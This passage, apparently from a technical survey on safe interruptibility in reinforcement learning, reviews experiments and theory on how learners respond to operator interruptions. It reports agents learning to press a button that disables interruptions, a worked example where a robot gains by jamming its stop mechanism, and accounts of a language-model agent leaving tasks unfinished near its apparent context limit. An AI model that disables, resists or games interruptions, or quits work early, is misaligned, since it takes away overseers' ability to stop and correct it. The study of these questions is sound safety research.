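When the operator overrides more than a third of the steps in the second state, this is positive, so w grows on average instead of shrinking. With q = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by about 2% per update. Every transition in the data is correct, and a table trained on the same data would converge to 0 in both states.

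According to *Reinforcement Learning*, such divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective, as their targets change whenever the weights change.

*Learning to Play* suggests on-policy learning as a way to improve convergence, but ordinary Sarsa, an on-policy method, learns to avoid interruptions. Safe Sarsa does not, but it estimates the values of the uninterrupted policy using states visited under the interrupted one. The 1996 convergence theorem does not cover that mismatch, which arises in any method that estimates those values from interrupted experience.

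*Learning to Play* also credits Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with showing that off-policy learning can diverge with nonlinear approximators such as neural networks, but their paper gives separate counterexamples for off-policy sampling and nonlinear approximation. In the first, a linear approximator diverges when the sampling distribution is changed, while the second uses a nonlinear function and needs no such change. They called that function somewhat contrived and left open whether a neural network could diverge in the same way.

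Some methods restore convergence in the linear case. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning as the two most important for estimating a policy's values. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) analyses the target network, a delayed copy of the main network from which DQN computes its learning targets. In the two-state example, however, an ordinary target network only slows the divergence, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. Convergence alone would not stop the answer from depending on D. The learner with one feature for both loading bays converges and is still biased.

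### What a larger network does and does not solve

With a better camera and a large enough network, the robot could tell x from y and fit both values. In principle, the shares would then stop mattering, as they do for a table, but only after enough training on both bays, because the network uses the same parameters for both.

Suppose x has the features (1, 0) and y has (0.8, 0.6), while the correct values of action a remain 1 and 0. The weights (1, −4/3) fit both bays exactly. But if the learner starts from zero and trains only on x, it arrives at the weights (1, 0) and values y at 0.8. A tabular learner would have left y's value where it started. Visits to y correct the error, but if interruptions make those visits rare, the wrong value can last for most of a training run and influence the policy.

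*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* tested how real networks respond to a skewed state distribution. It ran 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. Some variants sampled transitions uniformly from the replay buffer, while others favoured, to varying degrees, transitions on which the network had made large errors. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. A run counted as "soft divergence" if an estimate exceeded that limit.

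With stronger skew, the share of soft-diverging runs rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning. For double Q-learning, a more stable variant that corrects a tendency to overestimate values, it rose from 2% to 23%. No run diverged without bound, and estimates that had grown past a million typically fell back below 100. Agents tended to play worse in runs with unrealistic values.

With Q-learning, soft divergence was more common in the larger networks (67%) than in the small ones (53%), although the larger ones also played better. These results show that the mix of training data can destabilise deep networks, but they measure the effect of favouring training examples with large errors. An operator's interruptions would instead skew the data towards particular states, which might do more or less harm.

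### Networks trained on another agent's data

Interruptions also change which actions the data contain, since the operator's choice replaces the agent's. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) studies an extreme case, in which another agent chooses every action. The idea came from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

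In the "tandem" experiments, an active agent and a passive agent trained on the same batches of data in the same order. Their networks had the same design but different random starting weights. The active agent's actions generated all the training data, and the passive agent played only during evaluation. Each run lasted 200 million steps, and the main comparison used DQN with double Q-learning on 57 Atari games.

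The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two networks assigned their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the action the active agent would choose, but less so for the other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

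Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to a failure of extrapolation. The active agent seldom takes an action to which it has given a low value, so the data contain few examples of that action, and the passive network may overestimate its value. An active agent that made the same mistake would try the action, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate, but the passive agent never gets this correction. The researchers tested this explanation by changing one part of the set-up at a time, mostly on four games.

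| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It uses the active agent's learning targets | Gap shrinks only slightly |
| The active agent explores more | Gap shrinks |
| The game sometimes ignores an action and repeats the previous one | No substantial change |
| It has a larger replay buffer | Falls behind more slowly, but still substantially |
| It makes more updates on the same data | Performs worse |
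| 10–20% of its data come from its own actions | Gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data come from its own actions | Gap disappears |

The gap also depended on the size of the network. In CartPole, a small task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper networks had a larger one.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained one agent, froze its policy, and continued to train an exact copy of its network on the data that the frozen policy produced. The copy started out playing well, but its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. This happened even when it learned directly from the returns that followed each action, without bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for the actions in the data, but it played badly because of errors on the rare ones. Bootstrapping amplified the overestimates in the original experiment,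 but it was not the underlying cause of the failure. The failure therefore differs from the divergence in the two-state example, and a method that only guarantees stable bootstrapping would not prevent it.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. They compare this instability to overfitting from training too long on a fixed data set. Such overfitting is closer to what El Mhamdi and colleagues feared than the loading bay example is.

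These experiments involved no interruptions, so they bear on interruption only indirectly. An interrupted agent resembles the passive one wherever the operator is in control, but it generates its own data everywhere else. Since half self-generated data was enough to close the gap, occasional interruptions spread evenly over a task might do little harm of this kind. But interruptions usually cluster. If an operator always steps in near a cliff edge, an agent could choose 90% of its actions overall and almost none there. Ostrovski and colleagues mixed the two sources at random across the whole task, so we can infer little from their percentages about an agent that has almost no data of its own in one place.

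### Forgetting rare events

Even if the data once contained the transitions a network needs, the network may later forget what it learned from them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed this in a small task called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right in steps of about 0.01. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is higher further right. A player who goes beyond either end falls off, and the episode ends with no further reward. The best policy is to move right below some threshold position and left above it.

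A DQN quickly learned a nearly optimal threshold. As training continued, it alternated between a reasonable threshold and a policy of always moving right, which sends the player over the edge. The rate of falls levelled off at a constant value. A DQN's failure rate also became constant in CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

Lipton and colleagues attribute the falls to a change in the state distribution. Once the agent has learned to avoid the edge, new data contain hardly any falls, and the old falls eventually drop out of the replay buffer. Keeping all past experience and sampling it uniformly only delays the problem, because the falls become an ever smaller share of the total. Updates from other states then change the shared parameters, and nothing in the data keeps the values near the edge low. A lookup table would retain those low values. An on-policy version of the network also fell, so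 off-policy learning alone cannot explain the falls.

Operators often interrupt to prevent accidents such as falls. If an operator always pulled the player back from the edge in Adventure Seeker, the data would contain rewards that rise towards the right and no falls. A network trained on this data would probably predict that rewards keep rising past the edge, and the mistake would become apparent only when the operator stopped interrupting.

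In the tabular proof, the agent ignores some interruptions, but that may not be enough for a network with a replay buffer. Under the square-root schedule, if an operator tries to interrupt at every visit, the expected number of uninterrupted explorations between the 10,000th and the 20,000th visit to a state is only about 0.69, or 0.17 for each of four actions. If the buffer holds only the last 10,000 visits to that state, it will usually contain no uninterrupted exploration of a given action. The network will therefore rarely train on one, even though the agent still tries every action infinitely often, as the theorem requires.

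Replaying the rare events more often may not solve this problem. Lipton and colleagues report that methods which preferentially sample failures from memory did not improve on the ordinary DQN, though they give no figures for this comparison. Their result suggests that reweighting the replay buffer after interruptions might not help either, but they did not test this.

Their own remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to predict whether a catastrophe is near, and subtracts a penalty from the learning target when it is. Half of every batch used to train this second network comes from a permanent store of dangerous states, however rare those states have become. All the agents trained this way soon stopped falling in Adventure Seeker. In Cart-Pole, some had only a few hundred failures over millions of steps, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical DQN. However, the method needs examples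 of catastrophes, which a successful operator prevents. If interruptions were used as the examples instead, the penalty would train the agent to avoid interruptions.

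## How a network can learn to predict interruptions from their timing

A network can learn the timing of regular interruptions as well as its task. If an operator stops a robot every 100 steps, a network that keeps track of the steps can predict the next stop, and its value estimates and choices may then depend on how soon the stop is. This can happen even if the interruptions do not change which states the network trains on.

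A network can learn to predict interruptions from their timing only if it has a cue that is correlated with the time and if using that cue helps it fit its learning targets better.

### Where a network can find the time

The simplest cue is a clock in the input. Designers sometimes add one deliberately, as Pardo and colleagues did when they gave some of their agents the remaining time as an extra input, a number between −1 and 1. A battery gauge or the daylight in a camera image could act as a clock by accident.

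A recurrent network can use its memory to track time, without a clock in its input. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the time limit is fixed, elapsed time is as useful as remaining time, and an agent could measure elapsed time from the start of the episode.

The environment can also contain traces of elapsed time. Pardo and colleagues mention the distance an agent has moved forward, which grows during the episode. An agent can even create such traces through its own movements, so it may still be able to tell how much time has passed after all clocks and memory are removed.

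### Experiments on interval timing

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a task from neuroscience. The agent looks at a simulated screen and controls only the direction of its gaze. A red cue flashes, then a yellow one 10 to 100 frames later (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds). The agent must then wait equally long before it looks at a target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval between the cues.

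One agent had an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 128 memory units. It reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including some it had not been trained on. Its memory worked like a counter. The main component of the units' activity rose steadily between the two cues, then fell back to its starting level over the same length of time.

The other agent was feedforward, so it had no memory. It still learned the task, but more slowly, and it was less accurate and coped less well with new intervals. After the red cue, its gaze followed a fixed path across the screen, so where it was looking indicated how much time had passed. When the yellow cue flashed, its gaze moved to a second fixed path that led to the target. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", because the agent's own interactions with its environment serve as an external memory.

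The researchers also tried several variants of the two agents. An LSTM with fixed random parameters worked as well as a trained one, so the rest of the network only had to learn to read the time from it. When they computed the learning targets over segments of 10 steps instead of 100, the feedforward agent did much worse but the recurrent agent did not.

This experiment shows what networks can learn when they are rewarded for accurate timing. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which accurate timing brings hardly any extra reward. An agent puts an onion in an oven, takes out the soup after a hidden cooking time of 4 to 24 steps, and delivers it for a reward of 1. Nothing indicates when the soup is ready. Because there is no penalty for checking the oven, the agent can check at every step until the soup comes out, and no policy gets more reward.

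The network without memory did roughly that. Recurrent networks with 125 or 256 memory units waited before starting to check repeatedly. They waited longer when the hidden cooking time was longer, although their waits did not always match it. They also moved in many different ways while waiting, which Pednekar and colleagues take as a sign that the networks kept time internally and did not rely on a fixed sequence of movements. The researchers trained only four runs of each model on each task.

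In an extension of the task, the oven showed one of several signals, each with its own cooking time, and the agent earned the full reward only if it took the soup out near the right moment. With five signals, 42% of LSTM runs and 83% of runs with another recurrent design reached the required performance. This suggests that a network could learn to predict interruptions even if different warning signals had different delays, as long as the delay for each signal stayed fixed.

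In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. The activity of its memory units began to oscillate with a period of four steps. The agent still marked the interval correctly on other videos, including a blank one. Removing visual cues after training may therefore be too late to stop a network from predicting interruptions from their timing. However, the researchers only tested intervals of two to five steps.

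All three studies used methods that adjust action probabilities directly, not Q-learning. The result with the random LSTM suggests that a recurrent network can track time regardless of the learning rule, but a Q-learning network would still learn to use that information only if its training favored doing so. In all three studies, the interval also determined when a reward was available, so none of them tested whether a network would learn the timing of an event that made no difference to its learning targets.

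### When a timing cue changes the values

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. With no end in sight, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the episode ends after n more steps and the learner counts nothing after that, the return is

(1 − 0.99ⁿ)/(1 − 0.99)

which is 63.4 with 100 steps left and 9.6 with 10 left.

Whether a learner with a clock reaches these lower values depends on the kind of interruption and on the learning target. For the overrides in the table below, the operator takes over for 50 steps after every 100 steps. The agent earns nothing during those 50 steps and almost always obeys.

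| Interruption and learning target | Value 100 steps before | Value 10 steps before |
|---|---|---|
| Override, Q-learning | 100 | 100 |
| Override, ordinary Sarsa | 81.4 | 54.1 |
| Truncation, treated as a termination | 63.4 | 9.6 |
| Truncation, with a correct value for the last state | 100 | 100 |

Under overrides, the ideal Q-learning values do not depend on the clock. Write k for the clock reading, so that the learner estimates Q(s, k, a). The average target is

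r(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, k′, a′) ]

If the task does not change with time and the record contains the executed action, neither the reward nor the next state s′ depends on k. Therefore, if we copy the correct table Q* for every clock reading, each entry equals its average target, and Q-learning converges to the copied values. A network with these values could predict the override exactly and still choose the same actions as if no override were coming.

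Sarsa's target includes the forced actions, so its values fall as the override approaches. If the learner treats truncation as termination, the values fall more steeply because it counts no reward after the interruption.

The same comparison explains why training would lead a network to use a clock. Suppose the learner treats a truncation after every 100 steps as a termination, and the agent stays in a single state throughout. Without a clock, the learner has only one value, V, for that state. The target is 1 + 0.99V in 99 of every 100 updates and just 1 in the last, so V settles where

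V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V

which gives V = 50.3. The targets are then 50.7 in 99 cases and 1 in the other, and the average squared error is about 24.5. With a clock, the network can fit every target exactly. Since training reduces the error, it pushes the network to use the clock. Q-learning under overrides creates no such pressure, because the target for a given action in this task is the same at all times.

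In practice, however, a clock can cause problems even for Q-learning under overrides. The agent must try every action in every state at every clock reading. If the override always comes at the same reading, the agent rarely chooses its own action then, and the network's value estimates for the other actions have to come from other times. A clock that counts total steps is worse, because no reading ever repeats, so a table with an entry for each reading could never average out random variation.

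A visible countdown can also interfere with bootstrapping after truncation. Bootstrapping uses the value of the last state, where no time is left, but no recorded transition starts from that state, so a tabular learner never updates its initial value. If that initial value is 0, the learner ends up with the same values as if it had treated the truncation as a termination.

### From lower values to different choices

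The agent changes its behaviour only when the ranking of its actions changes, so a fall in value from 100 to 9.6 does not change what it does if every action's value falls equally.

Suppose a robot can either keep earning 1 per step or spend 10 steps preparing a better tool, earning nothing, and then earn 2 per step. If it never expects an end, preparing the tool is worth about 181 and carrying on is worth 100. If it expects the episode to end, preparing the tool is still better with 22 steps left (20.6 against 19.8), but carrying on is better with 21 steps left (19.0 against 18.9). A robot that can predict the truncation therefore will not start preparing a tool in about the last 20 steps before it, although its operator may have wanted the tool for work afterwards.

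Random timing would remove the cue, but the learner's value estimates would still be biased. If each step had a 1% chance of truncation and the learner treated truncation as termination, the value of earning 1 per step would again be 50.3, about half the value of the uninterrupted task. The robot would undervalue distant rewards at all times instead of only before a scheduled stop.

### What happens when the learner cannot see the time

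Pardo and colleagues describe a form of state aliasing that occurs when a learner can't observe the remaining time in a task with a time limit. Two situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the learner, so it averages conflicting targets.

The average also depends on what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues describe an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps. To this agent, the state appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode. If the agent always leaves the state at once, that chance appears to be zero. A change of policy can therefore change a state's estimated value even if the task and the time limit stay the same.

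This can cause errors in a table as well as in a network. In Pardo and colleagues' Two-Goal Gridworld, an agent starts in a random cell and has three steps to reach either a goal with a reward of 50 or one with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. With a separate table for each time step, Q-learning finds the best policy, which is to go to the closest goal if there is time and otherwise stay put.

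With a single table, Q-learning always moves towards the closest goal, even when the agent cannot reach it. Cells next to the larger goal correctly get a value of 49. For a cell further away, one visit in three happens on the last step, when the target is just the cost of moving, −1. The learner bootstraps on the other two, so the value is

⅔ (−1 + 0.99 × the best neighbouring value) + ⅓ (−1)

This comes to about 31 for a cell two moves from the larger goal, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. From four moves away, the agent cannot reach that goal in three steps, but the value of 12 still makes moving look better than staying still.

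The tabular convergence theorem does not apply here, because the outcome of a step depends on the time left, which the table's states do not include. Pardo and colleagues note that the best policy in this task does not need the time, since an agent could decide from its starting cell whether to move. However, leaving the time out of the states causes errors during learning. Methods that use complete returns instead of bootstrapping avoid this error, though they still cannot learn a policy that has to change with the time left.

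Pardo and colleagues found similar effects in neural networks trained with PPO, a method that adjusts a policy directly and also learns state values. In a task where the agent balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps, the network with a clock learned how the expected return declines towards the end, while the network without one slowly learned a single average value.

In their Queue of Cars task, a driver stuck in traffic has to reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance but carries a 10% risk of a crash. The network with a clock learned to choose well according to the time left and the distance to the exit. Networks without a clock settled on worse mixtures of waiting and overtaking. The mixture varied with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of a run.

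They also compared the two kinds of network on 19 standard simulated control tasks, with 10 seeds each. The clock improved performance and stability on several of them. On some of these, the networks without a clock did equally well at first but then stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues explain that as these agents got better, they reached the time limit more often and so received more conflicting returns. When future rewards counted in full (γ = 1), training without a clock often diverged.

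### What happens when the learner can see the time

A clock removes the conflict between the targets, but it also lets the agent exploit the end of the episode. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with the Last Moment problem. An agent in state A can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where it loses 1 at every further step. An agent with a clock learns to stay in A until the final step and then jump, while an agent without one can do no better than staying in A throughout.

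If the time limit is part of the task, the agent with the clock has found the best solution. If the limit exists only in training, jumping is a mistake, because the agent would be stuck in B if the task continued. Similarly, an agent that can predict an operator's interruption, and whose learning target counts nothing after it, learns to ignore any harm that would follow.

Pardo and colleagues observed this in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to hop normally and then dive forward just before time ran out. This "photo finish", as they call it, gained distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Without a clock, the robot did not learn to dive, and when future rewards counted in full, it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

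Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend giving the agent the remaining time only when the time limit is part of the task. An operator's interruptions usually are not part of the task, so adding a clock would make training more consistent but have the drawback of teaching the agent the interruption schedule.

### How to recognise erratic behaviour

We can call an interrupted learner's behaviour erratic if it shows at least one of the following signs, all of which an observer can check without examining the network.

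- The agent's behaviour changes with the interrupter's schedule. To test for this, put the agent in the same state at different times before an interruption is due. Hopper's dive is an example.
- Results differ widely between random seeds, as they did in Queue of Cars. The comparison has to include uninterrupted runs, because deep reinforcement learning often varies between seeds anyway.
- The agent fails when the schedule changes or stops. Hopper would fail this test as soon as its episodes lasted longer than 300 steps.

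A network that can predict interruptions is more likely to show the first and third signs, while one that averages conflicting targets is more likely to show the second. But a learner can show none of them and still have learned the wrong thing. For example, the warehouse robot that stays indoors because of the rain shutdowns behaves the same way at all times and would do so with every random seed.

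### Interruptions that an agent should prepare for

Sometimes people want the agent to know when an interruption is coming. Besides the nightly stop, Orseau and Armstrong mention a stop that the operator announces in advance. In both cases, the agent should prepare for the stop without resisting it.

A robot trained by Q-learning under overrides does not learn to resist them, but it does not learn to prepare for them either. Suppose the robot is carrying a box when an override is due. It will lose 50 steps of work, each worth a reward of 1. If it is still holding the box, it will also drop and break it, for a penalty of 20. Putting the box down first carries a penalty of 1. The Q-learning values are calculated as if the robot will keep control, so they give it no reason to put the box down.

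A learner that accounts for the override would put the box down, because this reduces the total loss from 70 to 51. But if it could jam the stop mechanism for a loss of 5, it would do that instead. The information that leads it to protect the box also gives it a reason to prevent the interruption. The operator wants it to count the broken box as a loss, but not the lost working time.

Orseau and Armstrong mention Armstrong's 2015 proposal to give an agent compensatory rewards that cancel the bias from a single interruption. They do not apply it to scheduled interruptions, but the robot example shows how that might work. If the robot received 50 for the lost time and nothing for the box, it would lose 1 in total by putting the box down, 5 by jamming the mechanism, and 20 by doing nothing, so it would prepare for the interruption without resisting it.

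But the compensation would have to be fairly accurate. If it were below 46, jamming the mechanism would again be the robot's best option, and if it were above 51, the robot would gain from being stopped and might provoke interruptions. In a real task, the designer would have to estimate the value of the lost time, which is the kind of quantity the agent is still learning.

### Language-model agents near the end of their context

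Developers of language-model agents have described behaviour that resembles both preparing for an interruption and hurrying because of one. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an agent fills its window during a long job, the software running it has to shorten the history or start a new session.

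In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when, by its own estimate, it appeared to be near the end of its context window, even when plenty of room remained. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition calls this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence of an emotion.

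The model also wrote more summaries and notes as it approached the limit. Such preparation would be useful before a scheduled interruption, although Cognition found the notes too incomplete to replace its own memory system.

The model had some information about its position in the window. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states in its documentation that Sonnet 4.5 tracks its token usage throughout a conversation. Anthropic also warns that Claude may try to wrap up its work as it approaches the context limit. If the software compacts the context automatically, Anthropic suggests telling the model so and telling it not to stop early to save tokens.

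Cognition had to put such reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It also found that the model behaved normally when it enabled a window of one million tokens but used only 200,000 of them. This suggests that the behaviour depended on the apparent limit and not on the amount of text the model had already processed. But Cognition gives no counts of unfinished tasks with and without the larger window. The figures it does publish, such as a 12% improvement on its overall evaluation, concern the new version of Devin as a whole.

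In a post on software for long coding tasks, Anthropic reports that its engineers had the same problem with Sonnet 4.5. Summarising the earlier conversation was not enough to stop the model from finishing too soon, so they cleared the whole context window and passed a written record of the work to a new agent. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* also describes agents that rushed to finish with room left in the context window.

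According to the post on long coding tasks, a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone, so the resets no longer served a purpose. Neither post gives a measurement that could show which account is right, and the comparison covers only these two models.

These accounts come from developers who worked with the models directly, and two companies noticed the same pattern somewhat independently and needed different workarounds. However, the accounts are anecdotes and do not establish the cause. Cognition suspects that training made the model aware of how many tokens its actions would use, but neither company traced the early stopping to training episodes that ended at a token limit. The model could also have learned to stop early from examples of people finishing work before a deadline, or from training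 that rewarded short answers. A controlled test would give the same model the same tasks and the same amount of text, vary only the limit it is told about, and count how often it stops before finishing.

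## Experiments on interrupted learners

Researchers can test safe interruptibility directly by training one learner with interruptions and another without, then comparing their behavior. They have published few such tests, mostly on very small tasks, and have measured either where the agent spends its time or whether it disables the interruption.

### Where the agent spends its time

In 2017, Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each update over recently visited states, to balance a pole on a moving cart. In the interrupted version, the episode ended with a reward of 0 whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units right of centre. A learner that avoids interruptions should keep the cart further left than it would in the ordinary task.

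Each learner trained on each version for at least 156 rounds. In every round it started from scratch and played 200 episodes of up to 500 steps. The table gives the cart's position over all the steps that Möhn counted, where negative numbers mean the cart was left of the centre.

| Learner | Mean, interrupted | Mean, uninterrupted | Standard deviation, interrupted | Standard deviation, uninterrupted |
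|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.116 | −0.056 | 0.374 | 0.450 |
| Q-learning | −0.160 | −0.074 | 0.394 | 0.485 |

Both learners stayed further left when interrupted, but the shifts of 0.060 and 0.087 are less than a fifth of the standard deviation. Their positions also varied less. Möhn writes in a note among his code that interruptions seem to limit the variance and do not move the whole distribution to the left.

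The code in Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, the first version of the study, shows that these learners used a linear approximator with a Fourier basis of order 3, not a neural network. The approximator describes the state by 256 wave-shaped functions of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed, and learns a weight for each function and action. States therefore share parameters, as they do in a network, but the learner cannot develop its own features and has no memory to track time.

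The first version reported a much larger effect. Möhn had counted the steps the cart spent on each side of the centre and concluded that interrupted Sarsa(λ) spent four to six times as many steps on the left as uninterrupted Sarsa(λ). The figure for Q-learning was two to three times. Armstrong then pointed out that this way of counting could make even a perfectly interruptible learner look biased. Möhn explains the flaw in a forum comment under the name rmoehn.

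Suppose two learners follow the same policy. Each spends 100 steps between −1 and 0 and 100 steps between 0 and 1, then crosses 1.0. The interrupted learner's episode ends there, so it has spent half its counted steps left of 0. The uninterrupted learner continues past 1.0, where Möhn did not count steps, then returns and spends another 100 steps between 0 and 1, so it has spent only a third of its counted steps left of 0. The interruptions therefore appear to have pushed the interrupted learner to the left, although both learners follow the same policy.

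Patrick LaVictoire suggested that Möhn stop counting as soon as the cart crossed 1.0, whether or not it was interrupted. With this correction, it was no longer obvious that interruptions had any effect. The results also changed from run to run. Across the five runs for which Möhn printed figures, the interrupted learner favored the left more than the uninterrupted one in seven of ten comparisons and less in three. In one run, Sarsa(λ) spent almost seven times as many steps on the left as on the right without any interruptions.

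For the second version, which produced the averages in the table, Möhn used the corrected count and ten times as much data. He mostly declined to draw conclusions and instead asked whether dropping the steps after a crossing was enough to make the comparison fair, and whether the distributions had settled. For Q-learning, the distribution of positions stayed fairly stable for six million steps and then began to change again. He listed his own programming errors as one possible explanation.

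Another reason for caution is that interrupted episodes are shorter, so 200 episodes give the interrupted learner less experience. Möhn also measured positions throughout training, including the early episodes in which the pole soon falls, so the averages reflect both what the learners finally learned and how quickly they learned it. The code for the first version uses a discount factor of 0.99 for Sarsa(λ) and 0.999 for Q-learning, and the second version loads data with the same labels, so the two shifts are probably not comparable.

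Even a clear shift to the left would not contradict the theorem about Q-learning, because Orseau and Armstrong proved it for overrides, whereas Möhn's interruptions end the episode. If the learner treats that as a termination, the value of positions near 1.0 falls and Q-learning can learn to avoid them. Möhn planned to switch to overrides, with θ rising and ε falling, to see whether the behaviour would come closer to the optimal policy.

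### Whether the agent disables the interruption

A button that disables interruptions gives a clearer measure than the position of a cart, because an agent that is indifferent to interruptions has no reason to make a detour to press it. But an agent may also leave the button alone because it has never learned what the button does. In the grid world of *Enter the Matrix*, an agent trained without interruptions earned a reward of 9,967 when nobody interrupted it. A person then took remote control of the trained agent 50 times and moved it away from its goal. Its reward fell to 5,655, yet it never disabled the remote control. Riedl and Harrison explain that it had not experienced any such loss during training.

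Leike and colleagues interrupted their agents during training. In their off-switch environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step. On the short route, it has a 50% chance of being stuck in the interruption cell until the episode ends at step 100. If the short route takes 10 steps and the detour over the button adds 4, an agent that skips the button earns 40 half the time and −100 half the time, an average of −30. Pressing the button always earns it 36, so an agent that maximises its reward will press it.

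Two deep learners trained for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts action probabilities using estimated state values, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, ignored the interruptions. It started by moving entirely at random, so it had probably pressed the button many times before it settled on the short route.

Rainbow's result depends on which action it stores. During an interruption, the environment replaces the agent's choice of "left" with "up", which leaves the agent where it is. If Rainbow stores "up", it learns that moving up in that cell achieves nothing, and its estimate for "left" comes only from episodes where moving left worked. If it stored "left", that estimate would include every step on which the agent was stuck, and pressing the button would look worthwhile. So this interruption can work like an override that lasts for the rest of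 the episode, and the result agrees with the theory for tabular learners.

The experiment also tested learning from a skewed state distribution. If the agent reaches the interruption cell after 5 steps, an interrupted episode contributes 95 steps of standing still, while an uninterrupted one lasts only 10 steps. About 86% of all steps would then come from interruptions. Rainbow's replay favours transitions with large errors, so these repetitive steps probably made up less of its training, but the data were still heavily skewed and Rainbow kept to the short route. The grid has at most 100 cells and the network receives all of it as input, so it has little chance of confusing one state with another. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks in which different situations look alike.

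Leike and colleagues score safety with a performance function that the agent never sees, which here equals the reward in episodes without an interruption. Pressing the button lengthens the route, which lowers this score by only about 4 points. Leike and colleagues note in a footnote that the measure is an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility and can fail if the agent has advance information about whether it will be interrupted. Such an agent could behave well in the episodes that count and in any way at all in the others. The measure would therefore be unreliable for a network that has learned to predict interruptions from their timing. In this environment a random draw decides whether an interruption happens, so the agent has no schedule to learn.

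The averages also leave out some of the variation between runs. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter, because A2C tends to be unstable. This makes the curves easier to read, but a study of erratic behaviour should include unusually bad runs. If they ranked the runs by reward, they would also have been more likely to discard an A2C run in which the agent did not press the button.

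In *Reinforcement Learning with Safety Mechanisms*, a University of Novi Sad paper based on a master's thesis, Pavlić reached a different conclusion about A2C. He trained DQN, A2C and discrete soft actor-critic (SAC) in the same off-switch environment. SAC learns from a replay buffer and rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. Pavlić claims that all three are safely interruptible with his settings if someone monitors the training and stops it at the right moment.

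He added this condition because of SAC, which at first took the short route to the goal despite the interruptions, as DQN did, but learned to use the button after about 1,200 episodes. A2C also mostly took the short route, though its rewards were less consistent because it samples its actions at random from its policy. On a second level, where only a longer route has an interruption, none of the three learned to seek it.

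The condition undermines the claim for SAC because Orseau and Armstrong's definition concerns what a learner does in the limit, as training continues. A learner that ignores the button at episode 1,000 and uses it after episode 1,200 is moving away from the required behaviour. Almost any learner, including ordinary Sarsa, would pass if we could stop training before it learned that interruptions reduce its reward. Somebody would also have to recognise when to stop. That is easy when the agent has to step on a marked button, but there is no such signal when the warehouse robot stays indoors. The agent also could not keep learning after its release.

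Early stopping could still be useful for an agent that will never learn again. The claim about DQN does not seem to depend on it, since Pavlić reports no point at which DQN began to use the button. But he reports no repeated runs. DQN's exploration rate also fell to zero, so it may simply have stopped trying the longer route.

Pavlić attributes the difference between his A2C results and those of Leike and colleagues to different networks and settings. The specific reason could be a lack of exploration. A2C usually includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. Pavlić gave this bonus a weight of 0.0001, whereas Leike and colleagues started with a weight between 0.01 and 0.1. His A2C agent may have settled on the short route before it learned what the button did.

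SAC's behaviour is harder to explain. It is off-policy, and its learning target uses actions from its own policy, so the theory suggests that overrides should not affect what it learns if it stores the executed action. Pavlić does not state which action his agents stored. If they stored the action they had chosen, we should expect SAC to learn the button's value. He also wrongly describes Q-learning as on-policy and Sarsa as off-policy, so his discussion of why the algorithms differ is unreliable.

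### Recent work with deep networks

More recent experiments have used larger networks and more varied interruptions, but were designed to answer other questions. The closest is the drone study by Conrad and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks under real overrides. The share of training episodes with an override rose from zero to one half over the first two million of five million steps. Each override began at a random step between 20 and 200 and lasted 5 to 20 steps. During the override, one of four automatic supervisors chose the actions.

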